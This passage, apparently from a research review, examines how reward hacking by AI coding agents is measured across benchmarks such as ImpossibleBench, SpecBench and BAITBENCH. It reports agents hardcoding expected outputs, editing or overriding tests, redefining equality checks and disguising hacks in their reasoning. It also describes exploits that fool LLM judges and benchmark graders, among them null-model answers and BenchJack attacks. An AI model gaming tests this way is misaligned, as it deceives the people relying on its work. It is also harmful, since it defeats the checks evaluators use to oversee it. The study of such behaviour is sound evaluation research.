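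OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5, hardcoded answers on one of the 145 unambiguous problems (0.7%) and four of the nine ambiguous ones (44.4%). Anthropic's Claude Code did so on 2.1% and 33.3%, and Google's Gemini CLI on 0% and 22.2%. Nine problems are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers added two of them while reviewing runs, which may have biased the set towards problems on which agents had hacked. But even if Codex hacked on both of those, its rate on the other seven would be 29%, still far above 0.7%.

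Codex hardcoded its solution in five of the 154 problems (3.2%), and four of those five were among the 6% of problems that were ambiguous. If 30% of the problems had been ambiguous and Codex had hardcoded at the same rate on each kind of problem, its overall rate would have been about 14%. An evaluator who compared the two versions of the problem set without checking the tasks would conclude that the agent had become four times as dishonest.

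Honest submissions can fail held-out tests even on unambiguous problems. On these problems, nine submissions from the three agents passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. The researchers judged only two of them to be hacks. Three relied on heuristics that don't solve the whole problem, and the other four were honest solutions that were too slow or missed an edge case. Each of those four failed just one held-out test. The agents made about 390 honest submissions on these problems, so this rule's false-alarm rate was only about 1%. But hacks were so rare that it still produced twice as many false alarms as correct detections.

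### SpecBench and its reference implementations

Zhao and colleagues designed SpecBench so that honest work would have a held-out gap of zero. It has 30 systems-programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent starts from placeholder code, a written specification and visible tests, most of which check a single feature. The held-out tests combine those features. For a database, one visible test might check that the program can join two tables and another that it can group rows, while a held-out test does both in one query.

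Each task comes with a reference implementation that passes both sets of tests, so no task is impossible and the tests don't contradict each other. As with SWE-bench, this doesn't establish that the tests would accept a correct program written differently. A bigger limitation is that a perfect program has no gap between any two test sets, even if one is much harder, so the reference implementation can't show how large a gap to expect from an honest programmer who makes mistakes.

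The SpecBench paper has something closer to that for one task, a C compiler. It tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for another project. According to the paper, people supervised that work continuously. The compiler passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Agents that worked on the SpecBench task itself, using a tree search, had a median gap of 55 points. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from the compiler accepting invalid programs. For example, it compiled a call that passed three arguments to a function with two parameters, where a standard C compiler reports an error.

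Calling the project "human-supervised" is generous. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, who ran the project, says that 16 agents worked "without active human intervention". He wrote and improved the tests and watched for recurring mistakes, but the agents chose their own tasks and wrote the code. The main evidence that the compiler is genuine is that it can build the Linux kernel and the database SQLite, which a program with memorised test outputs could not do. Even so, Carlini says that it "simply cheats" in one place, where it calls the established compiler GCC to produce the 16-bit code needed to boot Linux on x86 processors.

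The 14.5-point gap also depends heavily on which tests are held out. Of the 299 tests, 150 come from the GCC torture suite, a public collection of test programs that the agents had used while developing the compiler, so these tests were hardly held out. Zhao and colleagues report that the compiler passes the entire suite. If so, it passed 99 of the other 149 tests, or 66%, and the gap without the torture tests would be about 31 points. But 61 of the 299 tests contain invalid programs. The compiler passed over 97% of the tests with valid programs that combine features, so the gap would almost disappear without the invalid programs.

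Zhao and colleagues conclude from this case that reward hacking also occurs in human-guided development. But the agents that built this compiler weren't working towards SpecBench's 46 visible tests, so the gap can't come from overfitting to those tests. A better explanation is what programmers would normally call incomplete test coverage. As Zhao and colleagues note, the torture suite contains only valid programs, so it didn't penalise the agents for accepting invalid ones.

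The compiler is also a poorly matched reference for the other agents. Carlini reports that building it took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and almost $20,000, while a typical SpecBench search finished in two to four hours. The 40-point difference between the compiler's gap and the median agent's could reflect hacking, but it could also reflect the extra time and money.

### Does a gap mean hacking or lack of skill?

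Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, whatever the agent intended. They argue that the held-out tests introduce no new requirements, because the specification already calls for every combination of features those tests check and tells the agent that people will use the features together. A program that meets the specification should therefore pass both the visible and held-out tests. Whether the agent memorised the answers or stopped as soon as the visible tests passed, someone who relies on those tests ends up with a program that doesn't work.

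That is a reasonable definition for a user deciding whether to trust a program. It is less useful for judging the agent's behaviour, because a lack of skill explains several of the paper's results at least as well as deliberate hacking does. The paper sorts programs into genuine solutions, programs whose features work only in isolation, programs that miss edge cases, and deliberate exploits, which were rare. A typical failure was a database that passed 100% of its visible tests and 35% of its held-out ones. Each command had its own code, and these pieces didn't share the information they needed to work together. The paper says the agent was not deliberately hacking in this case.

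The gap was also larger for weaker models, as ranked by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Honest programmers with less skill would also show a larger gap. The pattern is also expected because all the models passed nearly all of the visible tests, so the gap was close to 100% minus the held-out score. Ranking models by their gap is therefore almost the same as ranking them by how many held-out tests they fail, which is an ordinary measure of programming ability.

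The high visible scores show that the agents responded to feedback, but not that they could have built a better program and chose not to. Zhao and colleagues could reply that a weak programmer ought to fail some visible tests as well, so a weak model that passes nearly all of them has clearly directed its work towards those tests. This is true, but programmers also fix their code until the visible tests pass, and that is usually what they should do.

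One experiment in the paper addresses this more directly by adding tests of combined features to the visible set and leaving the held-out tests unchanged. If an agent had the skill and lacked only feedback, the gap should shrink. On the database task it fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task it rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely moved, which the paper attributes to combinations that are difficult to implement. Lack of skill seems to explain much of the gap on some tasks and little of it on others. The database result doesn't establish deliberate hacking, since an agent may not notice a problem until a test fails.

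### Matching the reference to the agent's skill

For these reasons, the honest reference should be about as skilled as the agent under test. Suppose an agent has a held-out gap of 30 points. A perfect reference implementation has a gap of zero, so all 30 points look suspicious. If a more skilled honest agent has a gap of 10, the excess is 20 points. If an equally skilled honest agent has a gap of 25, only the remaining 5 points might be due to hacking. These numbers are invented, but the weaker models' larger gaps on SpecBench suggest that the choice of reference could matter this much.

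An honest reference can be matched to the evaluated agent on skill by comparing how they perform on similar tasks where the evaluator has removed the shortcut. If both solve the same share of those tasks and only one hacks when the shortcut is available, a difference in skill is an unlikely explanation. Held-out scores on the original tasks are unsuitable for matching because hacking lowers them. For example, SpecBench's lookup-table compiler passed none of its held-out tests, so matching on that score would pair it with an honest programmer who can hardly write a compiler.

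An experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, shows how to create such a pair. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train copies of the model to solve problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. The instructions named the function that would run the tests. In one condition, the model could replace the real tests with its own by defining a function with the same name in its answer. The other condition used the same starting model and problems but didn't have this loophole. The researchers ran each condition three times and tested the resulting models on 113 other problems, with ten answers to each problem.

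They counted an answer as a hack if it passed the model's own version of the tests but failed the real ones. Before training, the model hacked or tried to in 0.09% of answers. After training with the loophole, it hacked in 79%. In another 14% it solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function, so it tried to override the tests in about 93% of answers. The model trained without the loophole hacked in approximately 0%, even though the loophole was open during this evaluation. An honest reference needs this check, because it shows that the model doesn't use the loophole when it can.

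The pair is well matched at the start of training but not necessarily at the end. In some runs with the loophole, the share of correct answers that also replaced the test function fell late in training, while outright hacks increased. The model was apparently unlearning how to solve the problems. The researchers therefore also measured each model's coding ability on problems with the loophole closed.

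The researchers also trained a third version of the model with the loophole open, penalising every hack, which they could identify exactly by running the real tests. This version almost never hacked, but it unexpectedly solved more problems than the model that had never had the loophole, which complicates the matching further. One possible reason they give is that the model trained without the loophole may still have tried to override the grading function, perhaps under other names, which would be very hard to detect at scale. If so, that model is a less clean reference than its 0% hacking rate suggests. An evaluator could use the penalised model as a second honest reference and check whether the two give similar false-alarm rates.

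Penalties are riskier when the detector that triggers them makes mistakes. In the runs that ended in hacking despite such a detector, its accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over the course of training. In one of them, the model's answers became much longer, and the LLM judge was less accurate on long answers. There were too few runs to prove that the model had learned to evade the judge. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't train an honest reference against a detector and then use that reference to measure the same detector's false-alarm rate, because the reference may have learned to avoid being flagged while continuing to hack.

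Matching by training is feasible for a small model, since each run took about three hours on four H200 GPUs. The method should in principle extend to larger models, but it would cost much more, and only the developers of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra could apply it to them. Those developers would also have to remove shortcuts, including ones they don't know about, from many training environments, whereas the Qwen experiment had a single known loophole.

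Outside evaluators can get a rougher match by running the same model in the same scaffold, with the known shortcuts closed and an instruction to follow the specification. People should then read a sample of the runs. To compare skill, evaluators can run a set of tasks with no known shortcut, once with the instruction and once without. If the instructed agent solves 60% of those tasks and the ordinary one 62%, the match is close enough for most purposes. If the instructed agent solves only 45%, the instruction probably causes some of its held-out failures, and its gap would be a poor estimate of the ordinary agent's gap when working honestly.

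## Using tasks on which the honest result is known in advance

Finding an honest agent of the right skill is hard, and nobody can be sure that it never hacks. An evaluator doesn't need one if the task's design determines the result of honest work. For example, the honest pass rate is zero in the sorting task with a test that expects 3, 1, 2.

### ImpossibleBench

ImpossibleBench adapts tasks from two existing coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (a collection of programming-contest problems) and SWE-bench Verified. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the test files to create two impossible versions of each task. For the "one-off" version, the model changed the expected result of a single test, for example from 4 to 5. For the "conflicting" version, it kept the original test and added a copy that expects a different result from the same input. Each version has 103 LiveCodeBench tasks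 and 349 SWE-bench tasks.

The honest pass rate is zero only if the alteration worked. On SWE-bench, the researchers ran the altered tests against the project's real fix and against an empty patch, and dropped the alteration if either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They skipped this check on LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions to run. GPT-5's 2.9% on the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks is three tasks out of 103, so three faulty alterations could explain it.

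Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, and they received a list of failed tests after each attempt. They had a full set of tools on SWE-bench but only a loop for submitting code on LiveCodeBench. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their individual rates are probably of less lasting interest than how much the rate depends on the setup, which is clearest for GPT-5.

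| Tasks | Condition | GPT-5's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-off SWE-bench | Strict instructions | 76% |
| Conflicting SWE-bench | Strict instructions | 54% |
| Conflicting SWE-bench | Looser instructions | 66% |
| Conflicting SWE-bench | Strict instructions, with a way to end the run | 9% |
| One-off LiveCodeBench | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
| Conflicting LiveCodeBench | Strict instructions | 1% |
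| Conflicting LiveCodeBench | Loose instructions | 92% |

Every version of the instructions told the agent not to modify the tests. The loosest also told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible on these tasks, so an agent that hardcodes the expected answer is obeying half of a contradictory request. The strictest told the agent to stop if it found a test that contradicted the specification, explain the error, and not write code to get around it. Zero is clearly the honest score only under instructions like these. Switching from the loosest version to the strictest lowered o3's score from above 85% to 33%.

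Even under the strict instructions, the scaffold required a fixed number of turns, so an agent couldn't end the run by reporting a faulty test. When the researchers let agents end the run by submitting a phrase that asked for human help, GPT-5's hacking rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Most of GPT-5's hacking on these tasks therefore depended on the lack of this option, and an evaluator who leaves it out will measure a much higher rate from the same model.

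Other changes had smaller or less uniform effects. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average rate across models from 33% to 38% on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. More elaborate scaffolds generally increased hacking. On LiveCodeBench they did so for most models, even where the models solved fewer of the original problems. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but not from hardcoding answers. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate on impossible tasks close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Most of the remaining passes seem to come from code general enough to accommodate unexpected tests, so a pass isn't quite proof of cheating.

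Making a task impossible can also change what an agent does. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* tested four models in 24 scenarios that varied task difficulty, threats in the prompt and instructions against hacking. GPT-5-mini hacked consistently once the task became impossible, while Llama 4 Maverick rarely hacked at all.

### Agents that repair the test openly

Phan and colleagues object that contradictory tests can lead an agent to treat the assignment as broken and openly repair it, which is hard to call cheating. Most of Codex's hardcoding in *EvilGenie* occurred on ambiguous problems, so it may be hard to call cheating as well.

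ImpossibleBench instructs agents not to modify the tests, so an agent that edits one has disobeyed, even if it discloses the edit. But an agent can disobey this instruction without defeating the purpose of the task. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, an altered test wrongly required two references to the same Python class to be different objects. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the check and added a comment explaining why the old one couldn't hold. The benchmark counts the run as cheating, even though the new check is correct and anyone reading the file would see the explanation.

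How much this matters depends on the model. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 sort the successful hacks on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks by method. The Claude models edited tests in more than 79% of their hacks. GPT-5 and o3 used each of four methods in more than 14% of theirs: editing tests, special-casing the test inputs, returning different values on successive calls, and redefining equality so that a comparison always succeeds. If we leave out test edits, Opus 4.1's hacking rate falls from 50% to at most about 11% of tasks, while GPT-5's falls from 54% to no less than about 23%, so the two rates differ by at least a factor of two. This is a rough calculation, since an agent that can't edit tests may switch to another method. A run with read-only tests would measure the rates directly.

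Because every pass comes with a reliable label, the benchmark can also test detectors. LLM judges caught 86% to 89% of the hacks on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one hack that a judge missed, Opus 4.1 made a database setting behave as the altered test required and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model invented the excuse or misunderstood the task, and the label does not show which.

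Phan and colleagues' own solution is to make success look possible. In one CheatBench task, the agent has to count about a thousand jigsaw pieces by eye. The checker rejects the true count and accepts only an eight-digit number planted in a file the agent isn't supposed to read. The honest pass rate is again zero, but the task has no visible contradiction for the agent to repair. However, the evaluator gives the agent false feedback. An agent that has counted correctly has good reason to suspect the checker and investigate it, which brings the agent closer to the planted answer.

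### BAITBENCH and optional shortcuts

An agent given an impossible task can only fail or hack, but in *BAITBENCH* it can also do the task honestly. The agent receives a table of data and writes a program that predicts one column from the others. It can score its predictions on a public test set as often as it likes. The researchers then score the final program on a held-out set that lacks the shortcut.

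In the "entity overlap" task, the rows come in groups, as if several came from the same user. Each group has four training rows and one public test row. The target for a row with features x from group e is

y = β·x + b_e + noise,

where β·x is the part that a model can learn from the features and b_e is an offset specific to the group. The learnable part accounts for about 40% of the variance, the offset for 40% and the noise for 20%. An ideal honest model therefore has a typical error of √0.6, or 0.77 standard deviations of the target, on both test sets. A program that looks up the group and averages its four training targets has an error of about √(0.2 + 0.2/4) = 0.5 on the public set. The held-out set contains only new groups, so the lookup is useless there.

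In the "near-duplicate" task, each public test row has four near-copies in the training data with the same target. Copying that target gives an error of zero, whereas an honest model can't do better than about 0.8 on average.

The third task has no signal because its labels are coin flips, so no model can be expected to beat 50% on new data. An honest public score can still be higher. The smallest public test set has 20 rows, and by the earlier formula for best-of-n selection, the best of ten useless models would score about 67% on it. On the largest set, which has 20,000 rows, the best of ten would score 50.5%. Agents had instructions to keep every change that improved the public score and to continue until someone stopped them, so some of this overfitting results from following the instructions.

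Seven agents each had 180 runs, with ten datasets for each combination of three tasks, three dataset sizes and two prompts. The average hacking rate was 57.1%, ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the other 79, its rate was 46.8%. The average rate across agents was 82.5% on the entity overlap task, 72.5% on the near-duplicates task and 16.3% on the task with no signal.

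### How the judges reached those labels

The design of a *BAITBENCH* task fixes how well an honest program can do, but two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, labeled the runs. The published rates average their verdicts. The judges saw which files the agent had read and written, its calls to the evaluator, the final program, and the program's scores on the public and held-out test sets. They were prompted to label a run as hacking if the program contained an exploit, or if its scores showed the gap between the two sets that the task's shortcut produces, even when the code looked clean.

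The second criterion can flag honest work as hacking. The smallest near-duplicate dataset has 20 distinct training points and 50 features, so an ordinary linear regression can fit all 20 points almost exactly. It will then reproduce the targets of the public test rows, because these are near-copies of the training points. A programmer could submit such a model without noticing the duplicates. The overall hacking rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000, although the entity-overlap task didn't follow this pattern. The paper suggests the rate fell because larger datasets make the honest signal easier to fit. Accidental memorising could also explain part of the fall, and an evaluator could check this by running a plain regression through the same judges.

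Most of the hacking was probably not accidental. Another model read what the agents wrote in the 681 runs that both judges flagged, and found that in 59.3% of them the agent had identified the specific shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid.

Some uses of the shortcut may also have been legitimate. The basic prompt banned using the test labels directly but didn't mention groups that appear in both sets. When the same customers keep coming back, predicting from a customer's past average is normal practice. The second prompt ruled this out by naming leakage, duplication and entity overlap, and the average rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% under the basic prompt. The 54.0% is better evidence of hacking because those agents had been told not to use the shortcut.

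The judges agreed least on the task with no signal, where the Claude judge flagged 11.7% of runs and the GPT judge 21.0%. They gave the same verdict on 86.4% of these runs, but two judges flagging at random at those rates would agree on about 72%. The paper attributes the disagreement to different thresholds for treating a gain as noise. The judges' prompt also lowered the rate on this task. Agents often read the test labels and used them to compare candidate models, which their instructions prohibited, but the prompt told the judges not to count this unless it carried over into the submitted program. Counting every run that broke the instructions would have given a rate above 16.3%.

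### Letting the environment record the hack

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* detects planted hacks with fixed rules instead of a judge. Every action the agent takes passes through a wrapper, a layer of software with one rule for each hack. The rule returns 1 if the action uses the hack and 0 if it doesn't.

The paper applies this to 21 text games in which the agent can also browse a small simulated file system. Some games have a file containing the solution, and some have source code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games, the agent can read a file with the opponent's instructions or write to a file whose text appears in the opponent's view of the game. Twelve models played sequences of three games. On average, they read the solution in 12.7% of sequences, triggered a bug in 34.8%, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5% and wrote to the opponent's file in 3.8%.

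Using tasks with a known honest result avoids a judge's errors and costs almost nothing per run, but the evaluator doesn't learn why the agent acted as it did. The game instructions didn't specify whether agents could open other files, and the paper acknowledges that an agent exploring the file system may read the solution out of curiosity.

The planted bugs are more of a problem because a model that miscounts letters or forgets a rule can trigger them without having read the source code. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the bug accepts shorter guesses and fills in the missing letters correctly. In Tower of Hanoi, it lets the player put a large disk on a smaller one. Gemma 4 31B triggered a bug in 36% of sequences and GPT-5.4 mini in 40%, and neither used any of the other three hacks. Those results look at least as much like mistakes as like cheating. The paper argues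 that repeated use is a sign of intent, which is reasonable for solution files, but a model that misunderstands a rule will also break it repeatedly. One solution is to run the same games with the bug in place and the source code hidden, since any bugs a model still triggers would mostly be accidents.

A judge can add some of the missing information by reading the agent's reasoning in the runs the wrapper flagged. The judge then only has to interpret an action that is known to have happened, which is easier than searching a long record for one.

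Hacking mostly increased as the games became harder, whereas in ImpossibleBench agents hacked more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. These results don't necessarily conflict, because making a game harder reduces the chance that honest play will win, while an impossible task can't be passed honestly however easy the original was. In ImpossibleBench, a simpler codebase may leave the agent more time to find a way around the test.

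### Pairing tasks with and without the shortcut

A planted shortcut is more informative when the evaluator also runs a copy of the task that is identical except that the shortcut doesn't work. The agent's score on this copy shows what it can do honestly, and the difference between the two scores shows how much the shortcut added. If a detector reports that the agent successfully used the shortcut in this copy, the report is a false alarm.

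Cursor, the code-editor company, compared scores on the same software-repair tasks under a standard setup and a strict one, to separate coding ability from access to known fixes. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting passed 91.2% of tests under the standard setup and 82.0% under the strict one. The 9-point difference measures how much the score was inflated, not how often it cheated, since the model may also have looked up fixes it could have written itself. If the strict setup also blocked legitimate help, such as documentation, some of the drop was not caused by hacking.

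In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), hardening the environment reduced the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without lowering correctness. Those figures imply that the rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents evidently didn't need the exploits to do as well as they did, so comparing scores alone would have missed nearly all of this hacking. An evaluator who pairs tasks should compare both scores and recorded hacks.

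Pairing also makes small differences easier to detect. *BAITBENCH* didn't include versions without shortcuts, but it ran its two prompts on the same datasets. Of the 552 pairs with clear labels, the agent hacked under both prompts in 282, under neither in 188, only under the basic prompt in 55, and only under the prompt that named the shortcuts in 27. The hacking rate was therefore (55 − 27)/552, or 5.1 points, higher under the basic prompt. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of this difference is about 1.6 points, compared with 3.0 for two unpaired sets of runs of the same size. An evaluator without pairs would need more than three times as many runs for the same precision.

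The method also works for behaviour that varies by degree. Phan and colleagues measure flattery by asking a model for the probability of an event with and without telling it what the user believes. They divide the shift in its answer by the largest shift possible in that direction. For example, a move from 40% to 55% is 15 of a possible 60 points, so it scores 25%.

It is hard to close the shortcut without changing anything else. Deleting a solution file changes what the agent sees when it lists the directory, and deleting a repository's history removes information that honest programmers use. It may be better to leave the file in place and fill it with the answer to a different task. The evaluator can then record attempts to use the file in both copies of the task, although the shortcut works in only one.

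### From planted shortcuts to unplanted ones

Phan and colleagues warn that a low score on CheatBench means only that the agent didn't take the opportunities they planted. In the text games, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of sequences but wrote to the opponent's file in only 5.7%. Grok 4.1 Fast read solution files in 56.3% and never wrote to the opponent's file. Since an agent's rate on one planted hack can differ this much from its rate on another, it is unlikely to predict the agent's rate on a hack that nobody has thought of.

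A high score is no easier to generalise, because the designer decides how easy the shortcut is to find, which affects the rate. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* has six levels of concealment for its solution files, from telling the agent where they are to encrypting them among decoys, and agents hacked less when the hack was harder. The published rates come from the third level. Another designer could reasonably have chosen a different level and reported different rates for the same models.

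*BAITBENCH* describes its hacking rate as a lower bound on how often agents will pursue inflated scores when they can, but the same researchers' preliminary work suggests caution in reading it that way. They first ran five agents on autoresearch, an existing project in which an agent improves the training of a small language model. None cheated, even after the researchers added pressure and set unattainable targets. There were only a few runs, but a hacking rate above 50% on planted shortcuts is compatible with little or no hacking on a real research task.

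Audits of ordinary runs also tend to find less hacking. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues that covered several benchmarks, including Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges. In 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%), the agent had searched for published solutions or overwritten tests. Nobody had planted these shortcuts. An agent that takes 57% of the shortcuts it finds would produce a rate of 3.4% if it found one in 6% of its runs. So an evaluator who wants to use the hacking rate on planted shortcuts to predict the rate on ordinary tasks also has to estimate how often the agent finds a shortcut on ordinary tasks, which tests with planted shortcuts can't measure.

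## Building a reference agent that cheats or overfits on purpose

If a detector flags none of an agent's 200 ordinary runs, the agent may have worked honestly, the tasks may have offered no working shortcut, or the agent may have hacked in ways the detector misses. More runs of the same agent won't distinguish between these explanations, but runs of a reference agent built to cheat can.

Besides estimating the detection rate, a cheating reference shows how much credit the evaluation gives to work without merit. If the reference can't raise its score, there may be no usable shortcut. If it scores well and the detector flags nothing, the detector misses that kind of hack. If it scores well and the detector flags nearly every run, then zero flags in 200 of the agent's runs is evidence that the agent didn't use the shortcut, although it may have overlooked the shortcut rather than declined it.

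Evaluators can build a cheating reference in at least four ways.

| Cheating reference | Cost | Realism | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trivial program that does nothing or always gives the same answer | Usually almost nothing | Very low | The grader gives credit for no work |
| An overfit solution that stores the answers to the visible tests | Low | Moderate, since agents sometimes write one unprompted | How large the held-out gap gets when code only fits the visible tests |
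| An agent told to find exploits | Moderate | High for the actions, low for the way the agent talks about them | A usable shortcut exists |
| A model trained to hack | High, and it requires access to training | Highest, since it can hack without being asked | Whether the detector catches hacks that nobody requested |

### Programs that do no work

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built "null models", which return the same text whatever the question, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0. This benchmark gives a model 805 instructions, and a judge model compares each answer with a reference model's answer to produce a win rate adjusted for answer length. The best null model scored 86.5%, while the best verified score for a real model at the time was 57.5%.

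The researchers first tried constant answers that praised themselves, but these won less than 1% of comparisons. They then wrote a text that imitated the layout of the judge's own input, so that the judge misidentified the answers it was comparing. That raised the win rate to 76.8%, and an automated search for a better opening raised it to 86.5%. The search used a separate public set of instructions, so cheating this way doesn't require seeing the benchmark's questions.

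An evaluator who had tried only the self-praising answers would have concluded that the judge gives almost no credit to empty work. A cheating reference agent's result is only a lower bound on the score that meritless work can get, because a better cheat may exist.

Some graders are much easier to satisfy. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. In the tasks the do-nothing agent passed, a customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader checks only that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that looks up the ticket and refuses gets the same credit as one that never reads the request. In another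 2% of airline tasks, the grader searches the agent's reply for a piece of text, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

A do-nothing agent tests only the grader, because its runs contain no reward hacking for a detector to find. But it takes so little effort to run that evaluators have no good reason to leave it out. If it passes some tasks, they can report those separately.

Evaluators can also test a grader without running a model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) replayed τ-bench's published runs through the benchmark's grader. An empty run passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%, slightly below the 6% that Zhu and colleagues give for those tasks. The paper also corrupted one database entry or the required answer in runs that had passed, leaving the format intact, and the score fell from 1 to 0 in both cases. This checks whether the grader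 rejects work that looks right but is wrong, which a do-nothing agent can't test.

### Solutions that fit only the visible tests

An overfit reference is a program like the sorting function with three stored answers. For many coding tasks, a short script can generate one from the visible tests. SpecBench's lookup-table compiler is a much larger example, which Codex wrote without being asked to overfit. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues found that Codex had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table.

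The table shows that code with no merit can have a gap of 97 points on this task, though the figure depends on what the table does with input it doesn't recognise. Of the 299 held-out tests, 61 contain invalid programs that a compiler should reject. If those tests check only for a rejection, a table that rejected every unfamiliar program would pass 20% of the held-out tests, and its gap would be 77 points. It is worth trying more than one default before treating a gap as the top of the scale.

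A less crude cheat would use the table for the visible tests and, for everything else, the genuine compiler that the search had rejected. It would pass 97% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, a gap of 54 points, compared with a median gap of 55 for agents on this task. Deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench, so the similarity doesn't show that the median agent had hidden a table in its code. But the gap alone can't distinguish a program with a hidden table from an incomplete compiler, so somebody has to read the code.

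Hybrids like this are useful for testing judges. A judge that easily recognises a compiler made entirely of stored outputs may miss twenty stored answers in a compiler that otherwise works. An evaluator can vary the share of memorised tests to see when the judge stops detecting them.

Writing these references deliberately is much cheaper than waiting for agents to produce them. Codex's 596 runs on SpecBench cost $30,192, or about $51 each, and few of them would have contained a deliberate exploit. But stored answers are only one kind of hack, so a detector that finds them may still miss an agent that tampers with the grader.

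### An agent told to find exploits

Instructing an agent to cheat can reveal ways of cheating that the evaluator hadn't thought of. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent first maps how the grader gets its information and where it relies on something a tested agent could change. It then searches for eight kinds of flaw, such as answers stored within the agent's reach or a grader that runs in the agent's own environment. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it, and revises it to get the highest score it can without doing any of the tasks.

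The exploit has to use the benchmark's official entry point and only the information and actions that a model would have in an ordinary run. Without these rules, a high score could mean that the attacker had altered the benchmark from outside. However, BenchJack has the benchmark's source code while it designs the exploit, whereas a tested agent would have to discover the flaw from inside the task or remember it from training.

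BenchJack, using Claude Code as the attacker, got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, without solving a single task. It did less well on AgentBench, whose tasks are more varied. Wang and colleagues counted 219 separate flaws, most of which affected either one task or the whole benchmark.

Another coding agent then patched the benchmarks. The original exploits almost stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, only four of the patches had reduced the share of hackable tasks by more than half. Replaying an old exploit is therefore a poor test of whether a benchmark is still hackable, and a cheating reference agent should get a chance to adapt after every change to the benchmark.

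Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and repair on four benchmarks with sounder designs. After three rounds, the hackable share was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means BenchJack found no further exploits, but another attacker might. A patch can also break correct solutions, so the evaluator should rerun an honest reference after each round.

To measure a detection rate, the evaluator runs the exploits through the detector. An exploit that works on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified yields 500 hacked runs but only one kind of hack. The detector will catch nearly all of those runs or almost none, depending on whether it recognises the exploit, and neither rate is much evidence of how well it would catch other hacks. Twenty exploits with ten runs each would be a better test than one exploit with 200 runs.

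If the detector is an LLM judge, the evaluator also has to remove the instruction to cheat from the record, along with any remarks the agent makes about it. Otherwise the judge may detect the instruction rather than the hack. These runs also need good isolation, since an agent told to find weaknesses may look for them outside the benchmark too.

### Models trained to hack

A model trained to hack can do so without being told to in its prompt. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* trained four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to hack, using reinforcement learning on 1,461 programming-contest problems and scoring each submission with two evaluators.

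The lenient evaluator runs the submitted code inside an ordinary test framework and loads any files submitted with it. A submission can therefore interfere with the tests, for example by ending them early or changing how the framework reports the results. The strict evaluator calls the submitted function in a separate process, without the framework, and compares its output with the expected answer. Training rewarded the models for passing the lenient evaluator, and the researchers used the strict one only to audit the models.

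In one setup, the system prompt described three ways of interfering with the tests. During training, the pass rate on the lenient evaluator rose while the rate on the strict one stayed near zero. Hacking still appeared when the prompt prohibited it, but more slowly and less often. In another setup, the models first trained on synthetic documents about the testing environment, and the later prompt didn't mention hacking. All four models also learned to hack in this setup, so it is possible to build a reference agent that cheats under ordinary-looking instructions.

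The two evaluators make most hacks easy to label, but both use the same test inputs, so a program with hardcoded answers passes both. The Qwen models passed the strict evaluator on some problems, mainly by hardcoding answers. Treating a strict pass as proof of honest work would mislabel those hacks as honest runs. Held-out tests would catch most of them.

The choice of model affects the reference too. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the tests early, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly changed the reporting. An LLM judge that read the models' reasoning found that both Qwen models hid or disguised about 30% of their hacks in it, while Gemma and Llama did so nearly every time. A detector that relies on the reasoning might therefore catch 70% of the hacks from one reference and almost none from another.

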